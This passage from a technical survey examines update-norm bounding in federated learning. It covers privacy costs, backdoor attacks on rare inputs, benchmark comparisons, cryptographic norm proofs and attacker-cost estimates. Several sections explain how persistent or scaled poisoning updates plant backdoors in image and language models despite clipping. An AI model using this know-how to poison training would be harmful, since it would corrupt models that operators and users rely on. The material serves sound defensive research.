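Tuning also uses up some of the privacy budget, because every trial on clients' data reveals something about them. Mehmood and colleagues account for this by giving each method that needs tuning only a third of the budget for its final run. An operator who clips only to defend against malicious clients can try as many thresholds as computation allows.

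### Clients with unusual data lose the most

Clipping and noise can reduce average accuracy only slightly but reduce it much more for some clients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a digit classifier on one central data set, clipping each example's gradient and adding noise. They kept only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of every other digit. Without clipping or noise, accuracy was 97% on eights and 99% on twos. Either clipping or noise alone reduced accuracy on eights to 93%. Using both reduced it to 77%, while accuracy on twos fell only to 98%.

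Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that rare examples produce long gradients because the model fits them badly. These gradients outweigh the noise if the server adds noise without clipping, and if it only clips, there is no noise to obscure them. When the server does both, clipping shortens the gradients to about the size of the noise, which then obscures them. Training longer did not close the accuracy gap.

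The researchers found similar effects for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. A group's rarity doesn't determine the loss by itself, though. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model still recognized reptiles well, although they were relatively rare.

In their federated experiment, they trained a next-word model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round, a clipping threshold of 10 and noise of 0.001. These settings give a noise multiplier of only 0.01, far too low for useful privacy, so the experiment is closer to a defense than to private training. Overall accuracy was around 18%, about the same as without clipping and noise, but training took at least twice as many rounds. Accuracy was lower for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much higher for those with very small vocabularies.

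Simple posts produce updates that are too small to be clipped and point in similar directions, so they have more influence on the model. The gain for users with the smallest vocabularies is partly an artifact, because many of them posted mostly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single token that is easy to predict. According to the paper's introduction, users with bigger vocabularies lose the most, but the results show little difference for those with the largest vocabularies. The experiment still suggests that clipping with very little noise can affect clients unequally, even when overall accuracy looks fine.

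Later work has tried to measure and reduce such gaps. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure from Esipova and colleagues, who calculate the drop from the best model's accuracy to the private model's expected accuracy for each group, then compare the drops across groups. In the digit experiment, the drop is 20 points for eights and 1 for twos, a gap of 19. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) tries to eliminate the gap, and *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) examines whether another private training method has a smaller one.

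The server could preserve the average's direction and the relative influence of clients with long updates by shrinking all updates by the same factor, so that the longest just meets the threshold, but this would be a poor defense. If 29 honest clients send updates of norm 1.3, an attacker sends one of norm 39 and the threshold is 3, the server divides every update by 13. The attacker's update then makes up 51% of the total length of all updates, compared with about 7% under ordinary clipping.

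## Backdoors on rare inputs and attackers who persist

Clipping protects a model least on inputs that few honest clients hold, which explains why two early studies of norm bounding reached opposite conclusions. Sun and colleagues found that a norm threshold of 3 stopped a backdoor on handwritten digits. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors even when the server clipped every update, and they still succeeded when it also added a little noise.

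### Why the two studies disagree

Sun and colleagues' attacker tried to make the model classify ordinary sevens as ones. Most honest clients had correctly labeled sevens, so their updates kept counteracting the attacker's. Wang and colleagues chose inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that honest clients' data rarely or never contain. They call these *edge cases* and define them as examples whose features have a probability of at most $p$ among ordinary inputs, for some small $p > 0$.

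| Task | Rare input | Attacker's answer | Clients in total / per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (EMNIST) | Sevens from old Swedish church records | One | 3,383 / 30 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck | 200 / 10 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated class | 1,000 / 10 |
| Sentiment of tweets | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative | 1,948 / 10 |
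| Next word on Reddit | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word | 80,000 / 100 |

They tested defenses on the digits, CIFAR-10 and the tweets, with one attacker in every tenth round. That attacker sent 1% of all updates when each round had ten clients and 0.33% when each had 30. The server clipped updates to norm 2 on the two image tasks and 1.5 on the tweets. For weak differential privacy, it added noise of 0.001 to 0.005. Model poisoning succeeded against both defenses on all three tasks. Clipping slowed data poisoning but did not stop it.

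More noise stopped the backdoor on CIFAR-10 but also lowered ordinary accuracy. Accuracy fell more on correctly labeled Southwest planes, the kind of input the defense was supposed to protect, than on the original test images.

The digit task allows a fairly direct comparison, because both studies had the same number of clients in total and per round. Wang and colleagues used a tighter threshold than Sun and colleagues and an attacker who appeared a tenth as often, yet their backdoor succeeded. To test whether honest clients affect the backdoor's success, they also gave honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels. On all five tasks, the backdoor weakened as the honest clients' share of these examples rose from zero to 50% and then to 90%, though it was still fairly strong at 50%.

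But their thresholds may have been loose. If honest updates were as short as in Lycklama and colleagues' later experiment on the same digits, a threshold of 2 let the attacker send an update 3.5 to 12.5 times as long as the median. So we can't tell from these results whether a tighter threshold would have stopped the attack.

Wang and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs to control 0.5% to 1% of clients. They tested shares from 0.5% to 5% and found that smaller groups needed more rounds but still succeeded if training lasted long enough. They mention no defense in those runs, so an attacker may need a larger share when the server clips updates.

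### Common and rare inputs under the same bound

Lycklama and colleagues tested backdoors on common and rare inputs with a threshold of 1.5 times the median norm, which is tight enough to make the test conclusive. They also compared an attacker who takes part in a single round with one who takes part in every round. The setup was the same as in their comparison of thresholds, with one malicious client per round and ordinary sevens and green cars as the common inputs. The rare inputs were European-style sevens, which the attacker wanted the model to read as ones, and Southwest planes, which the attacker wanted it to classify as trucks.

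| Attack | Common inputs | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no bound | Succeeds, but almost disappears within a few rounds | Succeeds, and lasts at least 200 rounds on the digits |
| One round, with the bound | Fails | Fails |
| Every round, with the bound | Backdoor accuracy stays below 10% | Reaches 50% after about 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10 |

With the bound in place, the attacker needed both rare inputs and repeated participation. Sun and colleagues tested a persistent attacker on common inputs, and Wang and colleagues tested one on rare inputs, so both results are consistent with the table.

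The rare-input backdoor required surprisingly little change to the model. With updates clipped to 1.5 times the median length, one malicious client in 30 can move the digit model by 5% of a median update's length per round, or at most 3.75 median lengths in 75 rounds. On CIFAR-10, the server applied only 40% of the average update, so the attacker could move the model at most 7.5 median lengths in 500 rounds. Honest clients can undo changes this gradual if their data contradict them, as they did for ordinary sevens. But they have almost no data on Southwest planes, so the attacker's small changes add up.

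The bound also protects common inputs less well as the number of attackers grows. On CIFAR-10, as on the digits, one or two malicious clients per round had little effect, but 20 malicious clients out of 40 raised backdoor accuracy above 50%.

Lycklama and colleagues also compared model poisoning with data poisoning under the bound. On common inputs, attackers who only corrupted their data reached at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of attackers who could send any permitted update. The proportion was at least half on rare inputs, and both kinds of attack had about the same accuracy on images of random noise. The bound therefore removes most of the advantage that model poisoning gains from boosting.

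This is reassuring only if hacked devices are the main threat. Poisoning data is easier than hacking a device, so Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for ten times as many compromised clients, or 0.1%. Even with a norm bound, an attacker who can't break into a phone can still make slow progress on rare inputs by poisoning data.

### How long a small group of attackers needs

One phone seldom takes part more than once, but a group of malicious phones can keep pushing the model in the same direction. The number of malicious updates seems to matter more than who sends them. In an experiment by Lian and colleagues on an undefended server, one attacker who sent four boosted updates came within 6.1 percentage points of four attackers who each sent one.

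If honest clients' updates reverse none of the attacker's changes to the model, the number of rounds the attacker needs is inversely proportional to the share of updates that are malicious. The table extends Lycklama and colleagues' two results under this assumption.

| Average malicious share | Rounds to reach 50% on the digits | Rounds to reach 50% on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 1,250 |
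| 0.5% | 500 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 0.01% | 25,000 | 125,000 |

At 0.01%, both backdoors would take more than 10,000 rounds, which is already a long training run, while at 0.1% the digit backdoor would fit comfortably within that limit. The calculation probably favors the attacker, because backdoors fade when nobody renews them. In Lian and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 without a defense, the success rate of a backdoor planted by four attackers fell from 87% to 53% during 100 rounds of honest training. If a backdoor fades faster than a small group can renew it, its success rate may never reach 50%.

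### The argument from memorization

Lycklama and colleagues attribute their results to the way large models learn. Natural image and text datasets contain many small groups of unusual examples, such as cars photographed from odd angles. To do well on these groups, a model has to memorize individual examples, so it must respond to data that only a few clients hold. It can learn a wrong label for a rare input in the same way. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a norm bound can't prevent such attacks without also harming the model's ability to learn from unusual honest data.

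Two of their tests support the first part of this argument. Under the bound, a persistent attacker got the model to memorize images of random noise almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds. The attacker also succeeded on common inputs by adding an artificial pattern of pixels to them, which raised backdoor accuracy by more than 85% on the digits and 25% on CIFAR-10. The pattern turns an ordinary seven into a kind of image that no honest client has. Wang and colleagues also found that wider networks, which can memorize more, were easier to backdoor, but narrower ones were less accurate on their main task.

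The second part, that a bound strict enough to stop the attack would also block honest rare data, has less direct support. Neither paper measures how well a model learns correctly labeled rare examples at different thresholds, and the closest evidence concerns other defenses. Noise reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues also gave correctly labeled planes to ten honest clients, and the robust aggregator Krum never selected any of those clients.

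Tightening the threshold also fails for a simpler reason. If the threshold is so low that the server shortens all 30 updates in a round, the updates end up with equal lengths, and one attacker supplies 1/30 of the total. Halving the threshold then halves every client's contribution, including the attacker's, so training takes roughly twice as long and the attacker gets twice as many rounds. Clipping can remove the attacker's boost but not its ordinary share of the average, which is enough, given time, to plant a backdoor on inputs that no honest client holds.

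A theorem by Wang and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion from the size of the change a backdoor requires. It starts from *adversarial examples*, inputs with small alterations that make a trained model give a wrong answer. If alterations of size at most $\varepsilon$ produce the attacker's answers on $s$ chosen inputs, then changing the weights $W$ of a single layer to some $W'$ produces the same answers without altering the inputs, and

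$$\|W - W'\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{s}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's input signals for all honest and attacked examples. It is large when these signals are easy to tell apart. The norm measures how much a matrix can lengthen a vector. The new weights do not change the model's output on any honest example, so honest clients would have no reason to reverse the change. Because the new weights are a finite distance from the old ones, a limit on the size of each round's update only determines how many rounds an unopposed attacker needs to reach them.

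The theorem requires the matrix of signals to have independent rows, which is possible only if there are at least as many signals as examples. For CIFAR-10 that would mean a layer with more than 50,000 inputs, far wider than most. The theorem therefore makes the argument plausible for ordinary networks but doesn't prove it.

These arguments count against using a limit on each update as the only defense, but they don't rule out every defense based on norms, because a persistent attacker differs from an honest client with rare data. The attacker in Lycklama and colleagues' digit experiment pushed toward the same backdoor for 75 rounds, while an honest phone with an unusual seven might take part once. A server that limited each client's total contribution over all of training would stop a single persistent attacker and hardly affect that phone. It wouldn't stop hundreds of malicious phones that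 each take part once, since they would look much like an honest minority. None of these experiments tests such a limit.

### Norm bounding in recent benchmarks

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran many attacks and defenses under the same conditions, after finding that earlier papers used incompatible settings and sometimes faulty code. Attackers controlled 10% of the clients. Each round, the server randomly selected ten clients on CIFAR-10 and 30 on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Persistent attackers poisoned every round in which the server selected them, for 300 rounds. In the one-round attack, all the attackers took part once and scaled up their updates. The table gives backdoor accuracy in percent, averaged over the last 30 rounds for the persistent attacks.

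| Backdoor | CIFAR-10: no defense | CIFAR-10: norm bounding | FEMNIST: no defense | FEMNIST: norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, one round | 99.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Fixed pattern, persistent | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Pattern split among attackers, persistent | 37.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rare inputs, persistent | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| Optimized pattern (A3FL), persistent | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
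| Optimized pattern (IBA), persistent | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 |

Norm bounding stopped the one-round attack almost completely but had little effect on most of the persistent attacks. The persistent attackers didn't need to boost their updates. Dao and colleagues remark that the resulting updates differed only subtly from honest ones, so clipping barely shortened them. The results for fixed patterns agree with Lycklama and colleagues' finding that a pattern turns a common input into a rare one.

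The two attacks with optimized patterns also benefit from adjusting the pattern to weaknesses the model already has. On CIFAR-10, such a pattern fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had sent any poisoned update, so no limit on updates can prevent that part of the attack.

With norm bounding, the fixed-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10 stayed above 50% accuracy for 127 rounds after the attackers left, compared with 263 rounds without it. The bound hardly helped against the rare-input backdoor on FEMNIST, which stayed above that level for 184 rounds with it and 198 without.

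Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an attacker who controls 10% of clients far too strong to be realistic for phones, but in a consortium of 30 banks, 10% is only three banks. With a smaller share, persistent attacks would work more slowly. But clipping with a little noise also failed on two of Lian and colleagues' three tasks, even though only 4% of clients were malicious and none boosted their updates.

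Other ways of combining updates were not reliably better in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. With a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each parameter, the persistent fixed-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10 succeeded 83% of the time, more often than with no defense. Krum reduced that rate to 5%, but the rare-input backdoor on FEMNIST still succeeded 97% of the time. A method that changes the server's learning rate for each parameter according to how much clients agree removed the FEMNIST backdoor completely, but its ordinary accuracy in runs without attackers was 28%, compared with 75% for plain averaging and 73% for norm bounding. Norm bounding lost the least accuracy of the seven methods compared in runs without attackers.

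Benchmark results differ even for the same defense. With FLAME in place, a pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 84% of the time in Dao and colleagues' tests, but 28% of the time in Lian and colleagues' tests. The attackers in Lian and colleagues' tests trained three times as long per round as honest clients, which may have made their updates easier to recognize.

### Combining a bound with repair of the model

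Fenaux and colleagues offer a theory of why a single kind of defense fails. They describe an attack by $\delta$, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Norm bounds and filters work against attacks with a large $\delta$, because the malicious updates exceed the limit or look unusual. But any defense of this kind that lets the model learn will also let through some attack with a small enough $\delta$. The server can also repair the model after averaging by training it further on a small set of clean data. This removes weakly planted backdoors, but it can't remove a strongly planted one without damaging the model. Fenaux and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two kinds of defense, so that any attack small enough to pass the bound is also weak enough for the repair to remove.

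An attack that stays within the bound can still fail. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiment, malicious updates within the bound reached the model in every round, but honest clients corrected them when the inputs were common. The theory does not account for how many honest clients have relevant data, although the experiments on rare inputs suggest that this matters a great deal.

Fenaux and colleagues tested 13 defenses that used only one approach or combined several without following the researchers' theory. They broke all 13 with at most four malicious clients out of 20. Three of their own combinations withstood every attack they tried, including attacks by clients that knew all the honest updates in advance. One of the three combines further training with FLAME, which bounds norms, so norm bounding can be part of an effective defense.

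The amount of clean data seems to matter. Fenaux and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 model using 2,000 clean images, about 4% of the training data. Lian and colleagues had only 100, and further training lowered their backdoor's success rate only from 87% to 86%. But their server had used no defense during the attack, so the backdoor was probably well established, and under the theory repair would fail in that case too. Another method, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. It reduced the same backdoor's success rate to 21% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.5 points.

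Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning. Fenaux and colleagues suggest using public data or data from volunteers. Such data would probably contain few Southwest planes, so repair may work less well on natural rare inputs than on artificial patterns. The three successful combinations from Fenaux and colleagues also filter updates by comparing them with one another, which the server can't do when secure aggregation hides individual updates.

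## Enforcing the bound when the server cannot see individual updates

Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure or clip individual updates, and it can't rely on malicious clients to clip their own. Clipping the sum doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks honest and malicious contributions by the same factor.

The server therefore needs each client to prove that its hidden update is within the bound. The client can do this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A norm bound suits such proofs because each client can prove it using only its own update. Defenses such as Krum compare updates from different clients, which requires a joint computation on hidden data.

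*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compares its system, which checks each update separately, with BREA, an older system that applies a version of Krum to hidden updates. With 50 clients and updates of 1,000 numbers, EIFFeL took 1.1 seconds per round and was 2.5 times as fast as BREA. With 250 clients, it took 10.4 seconds and was 18.5 times as fast. BREA also reveals the distance between every pair of updates.

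### How RoFL checks a hidden update

RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, adds proofs to secure aggregation with a single server. It relies on *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes: the server can't read the number inside, and the client can't change it later. RoFL commits to a number $w$ by computing $g^w h^r$, where $r$ is a random mask and $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a group in which exponents are very hard to recover. Multiplying two commitments gives

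$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}$$

which is a commitment to the sum. The server can therefore add up numbers without opening any envelope. A round has five steps:

1. The server announces the bound. Each client trains, clips its update and rounds every entry to a small integer, typically of 8 or 16 bits.
2. The client commits to every entry, using masks from the secure aggregation protocol. It also sends $g^r$ for each mask and a proof that the norm is within the bound.
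3. The server checks the proof. If it fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.
4. The server obtains the sum of the masks, but no single mask, and compares it with the product of the $g^r$ values. If they don't match, some client used a false mask, and the server abandons the round.
5. The server removes the masks from the combined commitment and recovers the sum of the updates. This is feasible because each entry of the sum is a small number, of perhaps 32 bits.

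Most of the work in step 2 goes into *range proofs*, which show that a committed number lies in a given interval. An L-infinity bound requires one proof per entry. For an L2 bound, the client also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares are correct and that their sum is within the limit.

The L2 proof still needs a range proof for each entry because commitments use arithmetic that wraps around. Suppose numbers wrap around at 101 and the threshold is 3. The update $(10, 1)$ has a norm of about 10, but its squares add up to 101, which counts as 0, so it would pass the L2 check alone. Requiring every entry to be at most 3 in absolute value rejects this update without excluding any honest one, since no entry can be larger than the update's norm.

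RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a proof system with fast range proofs. For 8,192 entries, a client took 5.5 seconds to create its proof with Bulletproofs, compared with 610 seconds with Groth16, a general-purpose system. Groth16's proof was smaller, at 0.2 KB instead of about 1 MB, but Groth16 requires a trusted setup.

### The cost of the proofs

The client's work grows in proportion to the model's size. For 262,000 parameters, an L2 proof took 157 seconds on a machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client. Each client sent 75 MB, 72 times the size of an unprotected update. An L-infinity proof took about as long but reduced the data to 51 MB.

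Lycklama and colleagues also trained four models with 48 clients. The table gives seconds per round. The L2 times without compression for the two largest models are extrapolations.

| Task | Parameters | No proofs | L2 bound | L2 bound with compression | L-infinity bound with spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 26 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 2 | 280 | 53 | 38 |
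| CIFAR-10, large network | 273,000 | 21 | 2,250 | 208 | 131 |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 | 5,623 | – | 1,114 |

Compressing the updates reduces the number of entries that need proofs. The server fixes the starting parameters $W_0$ and a random matrix $P$, and clients train only a short vector $v$. The full model is $W_0 + Pv$. The matrix preserves lengths, so a bound on the change in $v$ also bounds the change in the model. On the large CIFAR-10 network, clients trained 40,000 parameters instead of 273,000, and accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

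With spot checks, the server asks for range proofs on a random selection of entries. It chooses the entries after the clients have committed to their updates and can no longer change them. If at least 0.5% of all entries exceed the bound, checking about 3,700 random entries misses the violation less than once in 100 million times. For 262,000 parameters, spot checks reduced the client's time from 154 seconds to 9.

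Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) object in *ACORN* to spot checks in a similar system because an attacker can corrupt a model by greatly changing one or a few entries. A client that enlarged only ten of 262,000 entries would pass RoFL's check about 87% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Spot checks don't work for an L2 bound, since a single oversized entry can make the sum of squares wrap around.

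The server can also check one round's proofs while clients train for the next, which sped up training by 39% on the large CIFAR-10 network and 18% on Shakespeare. If a proof fails, the server has to go back a round. The server waits for the check to finish before unmasking new updates, because an attacker might have altered the model to make other clients' updates reveal their data.

### Smaller proofs

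ACORN greatly reduces the data that clients send. It commits to a whole update with a single 32-byte value, while RoFL needs a commitment for every entry, which comes to over 33 MB for a million entries. Its L2 proof uses a theorem of Lagrange, that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. A client whose integer update $x$ is within the threshold $B$ can therefore always find whole numbers that satisfy

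$$B^2 = \|x\|_2^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2$$

For example, the squares of the entries in the update $(1, -1, 4)$ add up to 18. A threshold of 5 allows a sum of up to 25, which leaves 7. Since $7 = 4+1+1+1$, the client uses 2, 1, 1 and 1. If the squares added up to 26, the client would need four squares that add up to −1, which is impossible. The client proves that the equation holds without revealing the update or the four extra numbers. It also gives a rough proof, which takes much less work, that no entry is large enough to cause a wraparound.

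On the same four tasks as RoFL, Bell and colleagues found that the proofs added at most 5% to each client's data traffic. For an update with 262,000 entries of 16 bits each, the client's cryptographic work took 76 seconds on a laptop. A phone was about three times slower and would need nearly four minutes. At the same rate, a laptop would need more than three days per round for a language model with a billion parameters. These proofs therefore suit small models, or large ones in which clients train only a small share of the parameters.

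### Removing cheaters without stopping the round

If the server can detect an invalid update but not remove it, a malicious client can make every round it joins fail by sending one. If 0.01% of phones did this and each round had 1,000 phones, about 10% of rounds would fail. In a small consortium of banks, one malicious member could block every round.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues include RoFL in this criticism, although Lycklama and colleagues say that its server discards updates whose proofs fail. The disagreement may arise because RoFL uses two checks. A failed norm proof identifies the client that sent it, but a mismatch in the sum of the masks shows only that someone cheated.

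ACORN has one version that only detects cheating and another, ACORN-robust, that removes cheaters. In ACORN-robust, clients that share a mask both commit to it, so the server can detect if one of them lies. Removing all the cheaters can take many exchanges of messages. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) estimate in *Armadillo* that ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 exchanges when there are 1,000 clients, while their own design always needs three.

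In Armadillo, each client encrypts its update with its own key, and the server adds the encrypted updates. A committee of 512 clients holds pieces of the keys and gives the server only enough to decrypt the sum. If a client sends a bad piece of its key, the committee member who receives it can prove this to the server, which then drops the client.

Fewer exchanges help because phones often disconnect. In a simulation with 1,000 clients and a 12-second wait per exchange, a protocol that tolerates losing 10% of clients succeeded with three exchanges but failed with nine. However, Armadillo's clients send 660 KB for about 16,000 parameters, compared with 54 KB for the detection-only version of ACORN. Ma and colleagues did not test larger models.

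EIFFeL has clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update and a proof that it meets the bound into pieces, and sends one piece of each to every other client. The clients check their pieces, and the server uses an error-correcting code to recover the right verdict even if some clients lie, as long as fewer than about a third are malicious. EIFFeL can also enforce more complicated rules, such as ones that compare an update's direction with that of the previous change to the global model.

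The drawback of this flexibility is that each client's data traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients and 10,000 numbers per update, each client handled 132 MB. To keep updates that short, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed a CIFAR-10 network with 273,000 parameters and lost about 7% accuracy.

The table compares the single-server designs. Bell and colleagues calculated the data per client for 1,000 clients, 262,000 parameters and 5% malicious clients, and extrapolated the figure for EIFFeL. The numbers of exchanges come from Ma and colleagues.

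| Design | Data per client | Exchanges | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACORN, detection only | 1.03 MB | 7 | Abandons the round |
| ACORN-robust | 1.35 MB | 9–13 | Removes the client |
| RoFL | over 51 MB | 6 | Abandons the round if masks are false |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB | 4 | Removes the client |

The designs also require different degrees of trust in the server. ACORN-robust and Armadillo protect clients' data only from a server that follows the protocol. EIFFeL also protects the data from a server that deviates from it. Bell and colleagues say that ACORN's detection-only version gives this stronger protection too, and they refer to a proof in a longer version of their paper. Ma and colleagues dispute this, arguing that the usual proof method changes a hidden value later, which is impossible once a client has committed to it.

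### Splitting the update between two servers

Checking takes much less work if two servers share it and don't collude. The client splits each number into two random-looking shares that add up to it. For example, if numbers wrap around at 101, the client can split 7 into 58 and 50, because 108 wraps around to 7. Neither server learns anything from its own share, but together they can check the update and compute the sum of all clients' updates. This design goes back to Prio, a 2017 system.

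To rule out wraparound, Prio-style systems have the client share every bit of every entry separately, which adds more than 1,500% to the data it sends. An earlier attempt to avoid this extra data could accept updates 50 times as long as the bound. In a round with 30 clients, an attacker can replace the model by boosting its update by a factor of 30, so that check would not prevent the attack.

*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) enforces the exact bound with much less overhead. The servers first check that the sum of squares appears to be within the limit. If it does, either the update is valid or its true sum of squares is so large that it wrapped around to a small value. To tell these cases apart, the servers multiply each entry by −1, 0 or 1 at random and add up the results. The total is usually small for a valid update and likely to be large for one that wrapped around. Repeating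 the test makes an error very unlikely. The extra data is 22% for 10,000 parameters but only 0.5% for a million.

Prio+ reduces the data clients send, but its servers must first run a computationally heavy cryptographic protocol with each other. ELSA avoids that protocol, but its clients send more data.

The difficulty is finding two servers that clients can trust not to collude. Rothblum and colleagues report that Prio's approach is used in practice and is the basis of a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force. But companies working on federated learning told Lycklama and colleagues that organizations had struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside nonprofit running one of the servers. PINE therefore suits an operator that has a credible partner, since it has the lowest overhead of these options, while ACORN is more realistic for an operator without one.

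*NOMAI* (2026) has committees check the norms instead. Each committee holds a user's gradient in shares and adds it to the total only if its norm is within the bound. A trusted execution environment could also enforce the bound. This hardware runs approved code on data that the machine's operator can't read, so it could clip updates in the ordinary way without any proofs. Clients would have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

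### Valid proofs for malicious updates

A norm proof shows that an update is within the bound, but not that it came from honest training. An attacker can train a backdoor, scale the update to the threshold and produce a valid proof. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this in their definition of security, which lets malicious clients submit any false input within the permitted range. The slow attacks on rare inputs therefore work just as well under RoFL or ACORN as when the server clips updates itself. Even a proof that the client had run the training program correctly wouldn't rule out poisoned data.

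The proof also limits only individual submissions, so a client that submits ten valid updates has ten times the permitted influence. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests signatures that let the server recognize repeated submissions from one client. Clients in that design scale every update to the same length and can prove they have done so, up to small rounding errors.

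### Who adds the noise

If clients don't want to trust the server with the exact sum of their updates, they can each add a small part of the noise before masking. With $n$ clients, a threshold of $M$ and a noise multiplier of $z$, the sum needs noise with standard deviation $zM$ in each parameter. Variances of independent noise add up, so each client has to contribute only

$$\frac{zM}{\sqrt{n}}$$

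Local differential privacy would require each client to add the full $zM$ of noise. With secure aggregation, the smaller amount is enough, because the server never sees an update with only one client's noise.

If a share $f$ of the clients leave out their noise, the standard deviation of the total noise is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-f}$. When 20% omit it, the standard deviation is 89% of what was intended, which weakens privacy but doesn't eliminate it. Clients can allow for this in advance by each adding 12% more noise. Revealing noise to the server has the same effect as omitting it, because the server can subtract it.

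Noise from clients is harder to combine with a norm bound. In a model with $d$ parameters, each client's noise has a norm of about

$$zM\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With a million parameters, 1,000 clients and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise each client adds has a norm about 32 times the clipping threshold. If the proof covers the update after the client has added noise, the bound must allow at least that norm, and an attacker can omit the noise and send a malicious update about 32 times as long as intended. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness when clients added noise without secure aggregation.

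The client could instead prove the bound on its update first and commit to the noise separately. But it would also have to prove that the noise is random, for example by deriving it from a seed that the server helped to choose. Otherwise the client could hide a second malicious update in the noise. Such a proof would add to the client's work.

Lycklama and colleagues say that differential privacy combines well with RoFL. This is clearly true if the server adds the noise, since the bound can then stay tight. With two servers, each can add the full amount of noise to its own total before they combine the totals. The standard deviation of the combined noise is then about 41% higher than necessary, but neither server has to trust the other to add any.

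## The case for norm bounding as the production baseline

In most of the attacks that got past norm bounding, the attacker controlled at least a few percent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that no attacker could control that many phones in a large system, and that clipping gives such a system enough protection against untargeted attacks. Their argument has four premises: attackers control very few clients, the server selects only a small fraction of them per round, clipping takes the server little more computation than averaging, and it protects as well as rules that need more computation.

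### How many phones an attacker can control

The limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts at a Google workshop. They are judgments, not measurements of how many devices attackers have compromised. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which operates one of the largest systems the argument defends. Those two were well placed to know how hard it is to hack Android phones at scale, but their employer also had an interest in low estimates.

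Shejwalkar and colleagues support the limits with an argument about cost. Earlier researchers assumed that attackers control up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a large botnet, or hide malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware services and Android's device checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the training tasks change. Those engineers could earn more from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware.

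This is convincing against a share of 25% but much less so against 0.01%. Gboard has a separate model for each language and country, rather than one trained on a billion phones, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper estimates that each model draws on between 0.8 and 16.6 million devices. The table combines four of these estimates with the price of $25 per phone.

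| Next-word model | Estimated devices | Phones in a 0.01% share | Price | Price of a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 830,000 | 83 | $2,100 | $210,000 |
| English (UK) | 2.38 million | 238 | $6,000 | $600,000 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 421 | $10,500 | $1.1 million |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 1,660 | $41,500 | $4.2 million |

The prices leave out the engineers and the work of getting past Google's checks, which may cost far more than the phones. Even so, 0.01% is hard to defend as an upper limit for a small language, because a well-funded attacker could afford many times that share.

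The limits also assume that the operator keeps out fake clients, so the argument covers only operators that can already tell real devices from fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, and say that a company whose attackers operate millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning.

### How often the server selects an attacker

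If a share $f$ of a large population is malicious and the server picks $n$ clients at random, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is $1-(1-f)^n$.

| Malicious share | Chance with 50 clients per round | Chance with 5,000 | Average number among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 99.3% | 5 |
| 1% | 39% | almost 100% | 50 |

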